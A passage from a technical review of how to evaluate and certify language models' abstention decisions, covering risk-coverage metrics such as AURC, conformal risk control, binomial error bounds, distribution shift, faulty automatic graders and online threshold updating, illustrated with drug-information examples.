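Many researchers compare systems by AURC, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it as a training target. As Franc and colleagues explain, AURC is the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely. No one running a drug-information service would choose coverage that way. In the ten-question example, the first five answers add nothing to the AURC, so all of it comes from coverage levels that an operator with L above 2 should avoid.

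AURC also mixes the model's accuracy with the quality of its ranking. On a large test set, a model with overall error rate r and a perfect ranking has an AURC of

$$r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

which is 0.050 when r is 30%. A model that is wrong only 5% of the time but ranks its answers at random also has an AURC of 0.050. At L = 99, the first model could answer 70% of questions without an error, and the second should never answer. Geifman and colleagues proposed subtracting the best AURC possible at the model's accuracy. The resulting "excess AURC" is 0 for the first model and 0.049 for the second. It separates these two well, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, note that it still varies with accuracy.

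The problem also arises with real models. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compared image classifiers and found that EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. Yet EfficientNet-V2-XL could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM did so at every coverage below 50%.

A third difficulty is how much a confident error should count. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) showed that AURC is an error rate in which each error has a weight of −ln(1 − q), where q is the share of answers with equal or lower confidence. An error at the 99th percentile of confidence has a weight of 4.6, and one at the median 0.69. Traub and colleagues consider this excessive. In their example from a standard image test, AURC gave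 the better result to the score with lower accuracy and worse ranking, because a few of the other score's 446 errors were made with high confidence. Their alternative, AUGRC, averages the joint error rate over all levels of coverage, so an error's weight falls steadily as its confidence rank drops. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, using AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of them.

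For high-stakes use, there is a case for penalizing confident errors, since a threshold is least likely to catch them. Suppose two scores rank the same ten answers from most to least confident, and three of the answers are wrong. Score A ranks the wrong ones first, ninth and tenth, and score B ranks them fifth, sixth and seventh. A has the better AUROC (0.67 against 0.57) and B the better AURC (0.20 against 0.32). If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L, A is more useful at L = 1, earning up to 6 points against 4. At L = 9, B still earns 4 points by answering four questions, while A can't do better than abstaining on everything. So neither AUROC nor AURC is enough to choose the better score for every operator. The confident errors are worth checking by hand before relying on either metric, because those in Traub and colleagues' example were mostly images with ambiguous or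 incorrect labels.

The low-coverage end of the curve, where a cautious assistant would operate, is the noisiest. On a test of 1,000 questions, 5% coverage means 50 answers. Even if all 50 are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1% would take 299 answers with no errors.

Tied scores add more noise. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one common program put tied answers in an arbitrary order and drew a separate point for each, even though no threshold can separate them. This could matter a lot for language models that state their confidence in round numbers. If a model says "95%" for 400 questions, any threshold releases either all 400 answers or none.

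### What to report instead

An operator who can tolerate a certain error rate needs to know how many questions the assistant can answer within it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for Qwen-7B on multiple-choice science questions, one based on average token probability and one obtained by having the same model verify its answer. At 80% coverage, the second score reduced the error from 36.9% to 27.1%, and both rates would be unacceptable in medicine. But at a fixed error of 10%, it raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%.

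*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, reports the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and the error at 80% and 90% coverage. For high-stakes questions, I expect those coverage levels to be too permissive in many cases, and coverage at 1% and 5% error to be more informative.

Coverage should be reported at more than one error limit, along with the number of answers behind each figure, because a small change in the limit can change coverage sharply. In the ten-question example, coverage is 50% at a 10% limit and 80% at a 12.5% limit. The threshold should also be set on different questions from the ones used to test it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, checks on held-out data that the error stays within the target.

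A fair comparison of two systems requires equal coverage. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first has a lower joint error rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second answers far more questions correctly (72% against 4.95%). At these coverage levels, the second does more good if L is below about 8.4, and the first does more if L is higher. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. Matching coverage means raising the second model's threshold until it also answers 5% of questions, and then comparing the errors.

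At matched coverage, a system can have fewer errors for only two reasons: it gives better answers, or it picks better ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two exactly:

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of answers the new system corrects, divided by the number it releases, and G_dis is the share of its abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and an external threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 22.9%. A retrained model that abstains equally well but also corrects seven answers has nine errors, or 12.9%. Without the formula, someone judging a model trained to abstain could easily credit the whole improvement to better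 abstention.

Two scores that match at one level of coverage may differ at another. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proved that, for two models of equal accuracy, one model's risk-coverage curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if the same is true of its ROC curve (the AUROC is the area under this curve). Risk-coverage curves often cross, as they do for scores A and B, and the operator then has to compare them at the coverage where answering should stop, given the operator's own L.

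## Conformal methods: choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A risk-coverage curve comes from a sample of questions, so a threshold's low error rate on it may be partly luck. Conformal methods correct for this by using a calibration set (labelled questions not used in training) to choose a threshold that keeps errors on future questions within a limit, α. The guarantee holds even if the model and the confidence score are poor, but the assistant may then have to abstain on nearly every question.

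The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration and future questions together would not change their joint distribution. It comes in two strengths. An average guarantee means the error rate, averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, is at most α, so the threshold from any one set may be too low. A high-probability guarantee means the threshold keeps the error rate at or below α for all but a small share δ of calibration sets, such as 5%.

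### Sets of possible answers

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The usual version, split conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure, which works as follows with α = 10% and 99 calibration questions:

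1. Choose a score for how badly a candidate answer fits a question, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives it.
2. Calculate this score for the correct answer to each calibration question.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n questions, take number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new question, return every candidate that scores no higher than this.

If there are no ties, the correct answer to the new question is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being in the set. That probability is the set coverage. A weak model has the same set coverage as a strong one, but its sets are larger. The 90% is an average over all questions, so coverage could be 99% for questions about capital cities and 60% for questions about drug interactions.

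The procedure suits multiple-choice questions, where the software can score every option. Open-ended questions have no list of options, and *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer can take many equivalent forms. Researchers have therefore sampled several answers from the model and filtered them. But if the samples include a correct answer for only 80% of questions, no filter can reach 90% set coverage. *SAFER* addresses this by using calibration questions to estimate how many samples are needed, and it abstains if even the largest permitted number is too few.

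A set that contains the correct answer may still be of little use. If an assistant replies that the interval between Tylenol doses is "four hours or six hours", the user has to guess which is right. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) note in *COIN* that these sets typically contain wrong candidates. An operator could release an answer only when the set has a single member, but set coverage doesn't limit the errors among those answers. With 1,000 questions and 90% set coverage, for example, 400 sets might have one member. If all 100 sets that miss the correct answer were among them, 25% of the released answers would be wrong.

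### Conformal abstention

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from sets to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied this to language models, using a loss of 1 if the assistant gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. The average loss is therefore the joint error rate.

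The version they tested has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer by choosing the likeliest token at each step, then generates ten more answers with some randomness.
2. The same model judges how many of the ten agree with the draft as answers to that question. This count, from 0 to 10, is the confidence score.
3. For each possible threshold, the researchers calculate Lₙ, the joint error rate on the n calibration questions.
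4. They choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The second term counts the next question as an error in advance. If k calibration questions get a wrong answer, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With n = 500 and α = 0.05, k + 1 can be at most 25.05, so the rule allows 24 errors. Suppose the calibration set gives these results:

| Matches required | Questions answered | Answered wrongly (k) | (k + 1)/501 | Share of answers wrong |
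|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 6 | 0.014 | 5.5% |
| 9 | 160 | 13 | 0.028 | 8.1% |
| 8 | 200 | 24 | 0.0499 | 12.0% |
| 7 | 240 | 37 | 0.076 | 15.4% |

The assistant should answer when at least eight of the ten samples agree with its draft.

The proof starts from the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss over all 501 questions within α, which we could find if we also knew the next question's outcome. Under exchangeability, the next question is equally likely to be any of the 501, so its expected loss at that threshold would be at most α. The actual rule assigns the next question the maximum possible loss, so its threshold is at least as high. Since a higher threshold can't increase the loss, the expected loss is still at most α.

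This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. With 500 questions, α = 0.05 and a score without ties, the true joint error rate would exceed 5% for about 47% of calibration sets, and for one in twenty it would exceed about 6.7%. To be 95% confident that the joint error rate is at most 5%, the operator could allow only 16 errors among the 500 questions instead of 24.

### What the joint error rate leaves out

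In the example, the assistant answers 200 of 500 questions. With this 40% coverage, a 5% limit on the joint error rate allows a selective risk of

$$\frac{0.05}{0.40}=12.5\%$$

At that rate, answering does more good than harm only if the error penalty L is below 7. The limit on selective risk loosens as coverage falls. At 10% coverage, half the answers could be wrong, and at 5% coverage, all of them could be.

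Xu and colleagues argue that limiting selective risk is more useful than limiting the joint rate, because users can see whether the assistant has answered.

Tests that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ran with Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, show the difference. They used 3,200 calibration questions and a 5% limit on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have been somewhere. With a finer version of the match count, which weights each possible count by the probability the model gives it, the assistant abstained on 33% of questions and had a joint error rate of 3.5%. With the probability of the draft's tokens as the score, it abstained on 61% and had a joint error rate of 3.8%. Both scores met the limit, but about 5% of the answers were wrong with the first and about 10% with the second. The researchers estimated that their automatic grader could also have understated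 the true error rate by up to five percentage points.

TriviaQA was harder. With 800 calibration questions and a 10% limit, the assistant answered 35% of questions using the finer match count, and about one in five of those answers was wrong. Using the plain match count, it abstained on every question, probably because even drafts that matched all ten samples included too many errors, and the only stricter option was to answer nothing. The conformal correction didn't cause this, since a threshold chosen without it gave the same result.

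The correction matters most when labelled questions are scarce. At α = 0.05, the corrected rule must abstain on every question if it has fewer than 19 calibration questions, because 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds the limit. In tests with 10 or 15 calibration questions, it abstained on every puzzle. With ten questions and the finer score, the uncorrected threshold had a joint error rate of 7.9%. With 3,200 questions, the two approaches were almost identical.

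Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested three high-probability versions, but some of the results are hard to reconcile with the guarantee. With ten calibration questions and a 10% limit, one version abstained on only 0.4% of the puzzles. Even if the model answered all ten questions correctly, that would show only that its error rate is below about 26% at 95% confidence, so a valid method would have abstained on everything.

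### Why selective risk is harder to limit

Raising the threshold only removes answers, so it can't increase the joint error rate, but it can increase selective risk if the removed answers are correct. In the ten-question example used for risk-coverage curves, going from eight released answers to six removes two correct answers and keeps the wrong one, so selective risk rises from 12.5% to 16.7%.

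The proof of conformal risk control then fails at its last step, because a more cautious threshold may have a higher loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a case in which the expected loss comes as close as we like to the maximum possible. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that the danger comes from trying too many thresholds on too few questions.

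Suppose the limit is 10%, every threshold short of total abstention has a true error rate of 20%, and there are 100 calibration questions. Any one threshold has about a 0.23% chance of looking safe. With 1,000 thresholds whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks safe is about 90%. The rule would then choose it, and the expected error rate would be about 18%. With only ten thresholds, the chance that at least one looks safe is about 2%. The risk is smaller with real thresholds, because neighbouring ones release mostly the same answers and so make mostly the same errors.

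The problem also affects SGR, the search procedure that Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed in 2017. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that SGR may not find a threshold that meets the target, because it repeatedly halves the range of thresholds and so relies on risk moving in one direction as the threshold rises.

### Bounding the error among released answers

SGR also uses an upper bound on the error rate among released answers, which is useful even when selective risk doesn't fall steadily. For a threshold fixed in advance, the number of wrong answers among those released follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the error rate at which as few errors as were observed, or fewer, would occur with probability exactly δ.

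If 10 of 200 released answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 8.3%. To certify a selective risk of at most 5%, the operator could accept only four errors among the 200. Conformal abstention allowed 24 errors among the same number of answers because it limited the joint error rate, and only on average.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses this bound to choose a threshold. Its method, CIC, starts with K thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the calibration results. It calculates an upper bound on the selective risk at each threshold and, like SGR, divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the bounds, so each gets δ/K. It then picks the threshold that releases the most answers among those whose bound is at most α. If no threshold qualifies,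 CIC reports that the target is unattainable. The guarantee on selective risk holds with high probability, at least 1 − δ.

They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. They split the questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. The confidence score measured how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning. With a 5% error limit on TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 72% of questions and got 4.2% of those wrong, compared with 11.5% when it answered everything. For Vicuna-7B, an older model, there was a qualifying threshold in only one of the 100 splits.

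The theorem doesn't quite cover these results. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the calibration set as a threshold and allowed each one the full failure probability δ. They justify this by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, but such testing is valid only if it stops at the first failure, and their published algorithm continues past it. Average test error still stayed below the limit in most cases. One exception was Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a 5% limit, where the method found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits and the average error in those was 5.5%. An operator who obtains a certificate only after several attempts with different calibration sets should be suspicious of it, because the successful attempt may have been lucky.

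*COIN* (Wang and colleagues, 2025 preprint) takes a similar approach, using Clopper-Pearson and related bounds to decide whether to release a single answer to each question. Its guarantee also holds with high probability. In the reported tests on three datasets, one of which includes images, the method kept more correct answers than an earlier one while holding errors to the target.

Geometry-calibrated abstention reverses the procedure. The operator chooses what share of questions to answer, and Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the share of answers that will be correct. Suppose a model gets 300 of 500 calibration questions right, and the operator sets the threshold to answer 40% of questions. If the 200 released answers include 180 of the 300 correct ones, Bayes' rule gives

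$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{answered})=\frac{P(\text{answered}\mid\text{correct})\,P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{answered})}=\frac{0.60\times0.60}{0.40}=90\%$$

Small corrections for the sample size lower this to about 89%. The guarantee holds on average. It is also less secure than it looks, because the formula treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. With 300 correct out of 500, the true accuracy could easily be four percentage points lower than the measured 60%. The operator also can't set an error limit directly and has to try different answering rates until the bound is high enough.

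The "geometry" in the name refers to the confidence score, which measures how strongly the layers that store a model's factual knowledge change its internal state as it answers. On six datasets with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, this score had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.86 and beat eight alternatives on each dataset. On average, 75% of answers were correct, which would justify answering only if L is below 3.

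### Guarantees on average for selective risk

Other work from 2026 tries to extend conformal risk control itself to selective risk. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) starts by rewriting selective risk as an ordinary average in which a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention α. Because each abstention has a loss of α, the overall average is at most α exactly when the average over released answers is too. Raising the threshold can increase this loss, because withholding a correct answer changes its loss from 0 to α.

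Angelopoulos proves that the expected loss is still controlled if the choice of threshold is stable, meaning that adding or removing one calibration question has little effect on the loss. The expected loss can exceed α by at most β, a measure of the instability, so an operator can aim for α − β. If the confidence score ranks answers reasonably well, β should be small, because the running error rate crosses the limit once instead of hovering around it.

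Angelopoulos tested this on an image classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among the images it classified. The estimate of β was 0.006. Accuracy fell slightly short of 90% without the correction and slightly exceeded it with the correction. Learn-then-Test, an established method with a high-probability guarantee, was much more conservative. The weak point is the estimate of β, which Angelopoulos obtained by repeatedly resampling the calibration set and has not proved reliable.

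Aldirawi and colleagues make no assumption about stability, and the price is a larger margin. If the operator chooses among m thresholds using n calibration questions, the expected loss can exceed α by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}}$$

With 100 thresholds, the excess is 0.056 for 1,000 questions, 0.018 for 10,000 and 0.0056 for 100,000. They also prove that an excess of this order is unavoidable for the conformal rule in the worst case.

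These margins are too wide for most high-stakes uses. With a 5% limit and 1,000 questions, the margin exceeds the limit. Even with 10,000 questions, the correction to Angelopoulos's loss requires a threshold at which coverage times (α − selective risk) is at least 0.018, so at 40% coverage, selective risk would have to be about 0.5% or lower. With the same 100 thresholds, fixed in advance, CIC could certify the 5% limit at 95% confidence if about 3.9% of the 4,000 released answers were wrong. For an assistant whose answers are simply right or wrong, the binomial bound therefore provides a stronger kind of guarantee and requires less accuracy from the model. Angelopoulos's method may allow more answers when an average guarantee is enough and the operator trusts the estimate of β.

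### How many labelled questions a guarantee needs

The smallest useful calibration set is one in which every released answer is correct. If the true error rate were r, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Certifying a rate of at most r at 95% confidence requires this chance to be no more than 5%, so

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

Dong and Shinnou also tested a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs far more data when errors are rare:

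| Limit on selective risk | Answers needed with no errors (Clopper-Pearson) | With one error (Clopper-Pearson) | With no errors (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 1.5 million |

The choice of bound affected the results. With the 5% limit on TriviaQA, the Hoeffding bound yielded no qualifying threshold in any of the 100 splits for six of the seven models, while Clopper-Pearson yielded one in every split for four of them.

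The table counts only released answers. If the assistant answers 40% of questions, getting 299 released answers takes about 750 labelled questions. If it answers 10%, certifying a 0.1% error rate takes about 30,000 labelled questions. The table also assumes a single threshold fixed in advance. Dividing the 5% failure probability among 20 thresholds raises the requirement from 299 released answers to 597.

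An assistant that meets the 1% limit can easily fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. An operator who wants a reasonable chance of passing therefore needs a larger calibration set, so that the assistant can make a few errors and still pass. For a drug-information service, where someone qualified has to check each answer, a 0.1% limit may be too expensive to guarantee.

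### How much abstention is unavoidable

More labelled data can't remove a second limit. Suppose a model would be wrong on a share μ of questions if it answered them all, and μ is above α. The best possible score would withhold only wrong answers. It would release all the correct ones, a share 1 − μ of questions, and as many wrong ones as the limit allows. At coverage c, at least 1 − α of the released answers must be correct, so

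$$c(1-\alpha)\le 1-\mu$$

and the share of abstentions must be at least

$$1-c\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives this minimum and applies it to models that pick out names from text. With a 10% error limit, a 72-billion-parameter model with a base error of 24% must abstain on at least 15.6% of examples, and a 3-billion-parameter model with a base error of 42% on at least 35.6%.

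The paper also gives a sharper version for outputs that can be partly wrong. If the loss on each output is at most M, the 1 in the denominator becomes M. With a base error of 24%, a limit of 10% and M = 0.8, the minimum rises from 15.6% to 20%. The system has to withhold more outputs because withholding each one removes less error.

Real systems abstain much more than the minimum, partly because their scores rank answers imperfectly and partly because the confidence bound adds a margin. In Dong and Shinnou's TriviaQA tests with the 5% limit, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 28% of questions, compared with a minimum of about 7%. Qwen2.5-14B abstained on 38%, compared with a minimum of 4%, even though its base error was lower, at 8.8%. A better confidence score could recover many of the answers withheld beyond the minimum. If the minimum is too high, the operator needs a model or a search tool that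 gives fewer wrong answers.

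## Tests of the guarantees under shifting questions and faulty labels

The guarantee on a certified threshold holds only if future questions resemble the calibration questions and the calibration labels are correct. Users may start asking harder questions, or the software that graded the calibration answers may have marked some wrong answers as correct. Researchers have tested how far the error rate can exceed its limit in these cases.

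### When harder questions become more common

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a single threshold for each of three small open models. The questions came from ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. Their procedure is a Clopper-Pearson bound on selective risk, like the one in CIC, although they call it conformal risk control. They set the risk limit at 10% and allowed a 5% chance of failure.

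They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's confidence. The calibration questions had equal shares of each, but half of the test questions were hard and 17% were easy. Across 500 random splits of the data, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of the splits for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B.

An example with 300 questions shows how this happens. Suppose the threshold releases all the easy and medium answers and the more confident half of the hard ones:

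| | Error rate | Released with equal shares | Released after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 100 | 51 |
| Medium | 6% | 100 | 99 |
| Hard | 26% | 50 | 75 |
| All | | 250, of which 8.0% are wrong | 225, of which 11.5% are wrong |

The assistant is no worse at any kind of question, but it now answers more of the kind it often gets wrong.

The shift doesn't explain every violation, since 9–11% of splits exceeded the limit without it. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper-Pearson bound already allows for sample size. Noise in the test half is a likelier cause. For Qwen3-4B, each half contained about 500 released answers, so a threshold could pass calibration with up to 38 errors. The test half would then contain more than 50 errors by chance roughly 8% of the time. The procedure also tried 100 thresholds without dividing the permitted failure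 probability among them.

Sorting questions by the model's own confidence is also somewhat circular, because the shift then moves questions directly towards the threshold. When Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by a different model's confidence, the single threshold still failed in 31–39% of splits.

### Separate thresholds for groups

If the error rate is at most 10% in every group, it is at most 10% in any mixture of them. Salem and colleagues therefore gave each difficulty group its own threshold. In the shifted test, this reduced violations to zero for Qwen and Llama and to 11% for Gemma. Separate thresholds protect only against changes in the mix of groups, so the guarantee could still fail if the questions within a group became harder.

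Separate thresholds create two new problems. Each one has its own chance of failing, and some groups have too few calibration questions. Salem and colleagues address both with a hierarchy:

1. Arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and difficulty levels within each subject.
2. Remove groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions, and divide the 5% failure probability equally among the rest. With five groups, each gets 1%.
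3. Set the thresholds for the narrowest groups first. Then set each broader group's threshold using only the questions that the narrower groups left unanswered.
4. For a new question, try the narrowest group's threshold, then the broader ones. Abstain if none of them releases the answer.

Without any shift, the overall error rate never exceeded 10% for Qwen or Llama in 500 splits. But coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. Qwen's error rate among released answers was only 1.8%, so the hierarchy withheld many answers that a 10% limit would have allowed.

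Most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until its coverage matched the hierarchy's, it protected the worst-affected group about as well in five of six comparisons. The hierarchy's practical advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage automatically. However, the version they tested reuses the same calibration questions at every level, which weakens its formal guarantee. Using separate questions for each level restores the full guarantee, but lowered coverage by 0.6 to 5.5 points in a two-level test.

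The hierarchy was of little use on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. Without abstention, Qwen and Gemma were wrong on more than 56% of the questions, and they answered almost none under any method. At a 56% base error rate, meeting a 10% limit requires abstaining on at least 51% of the questions, so with a perfect confidence score the models could have answered nearly half. Llama answered 2.7% of the questions with the hierarchy, and the error rate in its worst group still exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points.

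### When the prompt or the task changes

An operator can also invalidate a threshold by changing the prompt. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating brought it down to 6.7% but reduced coverage from 67% to 36%. For Llama and Gemma, the same prompt change lowered the error rate to below 5%. The operator therefore has to recalibrate after changing the prompt, because it is hard to predict whether the old threshold will be too loose or too strict.

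In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose from a list of options, for example to identify what a customer wants. They calibrated thresholds on familiar tasks plus two others, then tested those thresholds on nine kinds of changed questions in each of three training runs, which gave 27 tests per model. With a 10% limit and the probability of the chosen option as the score, the smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 tests and the larger one in five. With a score trained to predict errors, these counts fell to five and three.

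Using a separate threshold for unfamiliar questions made little difference. Applying the stricter of two thresholds to every question gave the fewest violations (three and two), but reduced the larger model's coverage by about seven points. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

They also removed the correct option from some questions, so that any answer would be wrong. Their full system still answered about 60% of these. The same could happen when an assistant searches a collection that lacks the right document, because a calibration set of answerable questions doesn't test such cases.

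### When the labels are wrong

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied models that turn a question into a database query. For each of 508 questions, a model wrote 50 queries, and the confidence score was the share that returned the most common result. The researchers then used conformal risk control to set a threshold with a 10% limit on the joint error rate.

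An automatic grader produced the calibration labels. It runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and accepts the answer if the results match. This test is too lenient because different queries can return the same result by coincidence. For example, a query for patients over 65 and one for patients aged 65 or over return the same list if no patient in the database is exactly 65.

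Liu and colleagues compared these labels with a stricter grader, which requires the results to match on many databases, and with two database experts who didn't know how either grader had marked the answers:

| How the answers were graded | Joint error rate, XiYan-32B | Joint error rate, Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One database (used to set the threshold) | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
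| Two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The system's error rate was within the 10% limit when measured with its own labels, but the rate based on the experts' judgments was about twice as high on one model and 1.7 times as high on the other.

Coincidental matches were only part of the cause. The stricter grader was also unreliable, because some of the reference queries were wrong. One looked up a student as "timmothy ward" in a database that stores the name with capitals, so it found nothing, and the grader rejected a model's correct answer. The grader also accepts a wrong answer when a model makes the same mistake as the reference query. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query. The experts judged that 15–18% of the answers the stricter grader accepted were wrong, and that most of those it rejected were right.

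The expert figures cover one run of each model, and Liu and colleagues had not planned this comparison. The error rate the experts found differed from the reported one by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on how disputed and ambiguous cases were treated.

### What this means for factual questions

The effect of a faulty grader depends on which way it errs. Suppose a share r of released answers is wrong, and the grader accepts a share a of the wrong answers and rejects a share b of the correct ones. The error rate it reports is

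$$r_{\text{reported}}=(1-a)\,r+b\,(1-r)$$

If the grader marks half of the wrong answers as correct and makes no other mistakes, a reported error rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. More calibration questions won't correct this, because their labels will be faulty in the same way.

Random mistakes have the opposite effect when most answers are correct. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong and the grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, it will report about 14 errors. When Salem and colleagues did this to Qwen's calibration labels, coverage fell from 85% to 8.5% and the error rate never exceeded the limit. *IntroConformal* (2026), which tested models that describe images, found that random label errors raised abstention from 25% to 77% while the error rate stayed within the limit. It warns that systematic errors could instead make the threshold too permissive.

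Developers often use another language model to grade factual answers, and these graders can be too strict or too lenient. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*) found that a grading model given reference answers wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted five. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grading legal answers against official ones accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones. With that grader, an assistant that never made a mistake would appear wrong 15% of the time, and no threshold could meet a 5% error limit.

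Other model graders are much more lenient. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that the graders it tested accepted 18–55% of wrong answers at their default settings. If a grader accepts 55% of wrong answers, a reported error rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 11%.

High agreement between a model and human graders is good evidence that the grades are correct only if the humans checked the facts. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a model agreed with two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But all three compared the answers with the same references, so an outdated reference would have led all three to the same wrong grade.

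A grader may also share the assistant's errors. If both models have wrongly learned that two Extra Strength Tylenol caplets are allowed every four hours, the grader will mark a confident wrong answer as correct. The threshold is least likely to screen out confident answers, so a grader's average accuracy could understate the problem.

One remedy is to certify the grader too. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates a model grader to limit the share of its accepted verdicts that are wrong, and lets it abstain when its confidence is low. People should then grade the cases on which it abstains, because discarding them would leave a calibration set of answers that are easy to check. A simpler option for high-stakes questions is to have experts check a random sample of released answers instead of using an automatic grader.

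### Adjusting the threshold during use

An operator could also update the threshold as conditions change. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) propose ExAUL, which learns from a user's thumbs up or down. For each question, it picks one of 1,000 thresholds at random, giving more weight to those that have worked well. If the assistant answers, the user's verdict also applies to every other threshold that would have released the answer. ExAUL then lowers the weight of thresholds that release wrong answers and, to a lesser extent, of those that abstain.

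The method doesn't assume exchangeability, so its guarantee holds however the questions change, even if someone chooses them to cause errors. But the guarantee tightens slowly. With 80% coverage and 95% confidence, selective risk could exceed the limit by about nine percentage points after 30,000 questions, and by one point after 2.5 million.

The method often did better than this in tests. In simulated conversations with a 10% limit, its error rate was about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without abstention. But when 80% of the questions came from the harder of two datasets, GPT-5.4's error rate was still 13.8% after 60,000 questions. The guarantee also applies only to the stream as a whole, and across these tests the error rate was about 16–21% on the harder dataset and 5–7% on the easier one.

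ExAUL requires a verdict on whether each answer it releases is correct. In the tests with the two datasets, a language model that was given the correct answers provided the verdicts. Users rarely know the correct answer. Someone who follows a wrong answer and takes a second dose of Tylenol two hours early may feel fine and give a thumbs up. If users notice only a quarter of the wrong answers and the system counts silence as approval, it could settle at a reported error rate of 5% when the true rate is 20%.

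Learning by trial also puts early users at risk. ExAUL starts with all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally likely, so at first it has a 30% chance of releasing an answer with a confidence score of 0.3. For medical questions, it would be safer to start from a certified threshold and loosen it only after experts have checked a sample of answers.

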